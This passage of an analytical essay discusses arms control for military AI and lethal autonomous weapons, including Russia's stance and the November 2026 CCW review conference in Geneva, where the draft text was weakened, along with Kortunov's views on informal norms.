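Another reply is that treaties can have some value without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, yet it helped make such weapons disreputable. But the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. An unverified ban on autonomous weapons might restrain governments that care about their reputation but do little to restrain one that believes it needs the weapons to survive.

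AI is also hard to control because civilians and armies use the same technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, says that AI, unlike landmines and missiles, has many non-military uses, and concludes that a ban on all military applications is probably infeasible. An earlier CNAS report (2021) compares AI to the internal combustion engine. No one would try to ban engines from armies, but states can still agree on rules for particular vehicles.

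Péczeli (2024) accepts much of this but argues that arms control can manage competition in new technologies without limiting their development. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, likewise examine the features that make AI hard to control and propose steps that would make later agreements more likely. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, reviews a wider set of tools that includes export controls, technical standards and codes of conduct as well as treaties. These writers defend a more modest kind of arms control than Kortunov, who hopes to shut down whole areas of the race, but they share his interest in informal norms.

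Private developers complicate arms control because they, not defence ministries, build most advanced AI. Kortunov recognised this in 2019, when he gave companies a role equal to that of states. A company can refuse to sell to an army, but governments can pressure domestic firms or buy from others, and a company cannot recall a model that anyone can download. Kortunov also warned that year that deterrence does not work on terrorist organisations. He was referring to nuclear terrorism, but the warning applies at least as well to cheap drones running free software, which are far easier to get than a nuclear bomb.

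These differences limit the comparison with nuclear weapons. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that some analysts find the comparison useful for understanding strategic competition in AI, while others think it distracts from the new frameworks that AI needs. Campaigners also drew the comparison in November 2026, when they warned of an approaching "Oppenheimer moment", according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). The comparison is useful for understanding the politics of mistrust and for suggesting remedies such as hotlines and exchanges of information, but it is a poor guide to counting and inspection and can mislead about motives. Fear of mutual destruction gave Moscow and Washington a strong shared reason to limit nuclear weapons, but most autonomous weapons create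 no such fear. This objection applies less to Kortunov than to many others, because he said from the start that AI would need different forms of control.

### Russia and the talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular arms through separate protocols. By 2022, 30 countries supported a ban. Stuart Russell (2022), an AI researcher who has taken part in the debate since 2013, blamed the lack of progress on the United States and Russia, which he wrote had combined to prevent any discussion of a legally binding instrument. The United States had proposed a non-binding code of conduct in 2021.

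Moscow considers existing international law sufficient. RUSSTRAT's *Moscow is not on the side of killer robots*, a sympathetic account from a Russian think tank, adds that combat robots save the lives of a country's own soldiers and that protocols adopted without Russia would be worthless. It also cites Vladimir Ermakov, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, as saying that Russia was ready to keep talking. Some Russian experts outside government hold similar views. PIR Center (2026) reports that at a seminar in April 2026, Vadim Kozyulin argued that it was impossible to ban lethal autonomous systems or stop their development, and that they could comply with humanitarian law. He added that humans must answer for everything AI systems do.

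The most recent test came at a five-day CCW review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Russia held up the opening on 16 November in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A clear majority of states then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

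*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two countries weakened the draft text. By Thursday evening, the drafters had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The proposed protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, a still weaker version kept the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

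The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but its content and legal status remain open. Løvold clearly wants a treaty, but the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the talks had produced no binding limits, only a softened agreement to keep working on new rules for the next two years. The United States and Russia can each still veto the result.

In his 2019 statement, Kortunov wanted to prevent the development of lethal autonomous weapons while there was still time, which conflicts with Moscow's position that no new law is needed. They are closer on method than they appear, because Kortunov expects informal norms to matter more than formal agreements and so has no strong reason to insist on a binding protocol. In the columns discussed here, he neither criticises Russia's position on these weapons nor asks why Moscow wants a comprehensive treaty for space but refuses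 to negotiate one for autonomous weapons. The likely reason, though this is an inference, is that Russia fears American superiority in space and finds drones useful in Ukraine. Its lag in AI could lead it to seek limits on stronger rivals or to oppose limits that would make its own inferiority permanent.

In September 2024, Kortunov preferred an imperfect compromise to an endless fight over principle. By that standard, he might see some merit in the Geneva text, because it keeps Russia and the United States in the talks. But he meant compromises on practical problems, and the text does not yet settle any.

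Supporters of a ban may now seek one outside the CCW. Bode and colleagues (2023) had already argued that global rules were still possible if a state or group of states led such an effort. The precedent is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which most countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty made these mines much less acceptable, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they felt threatened by Russia after it invaded Ukraine.
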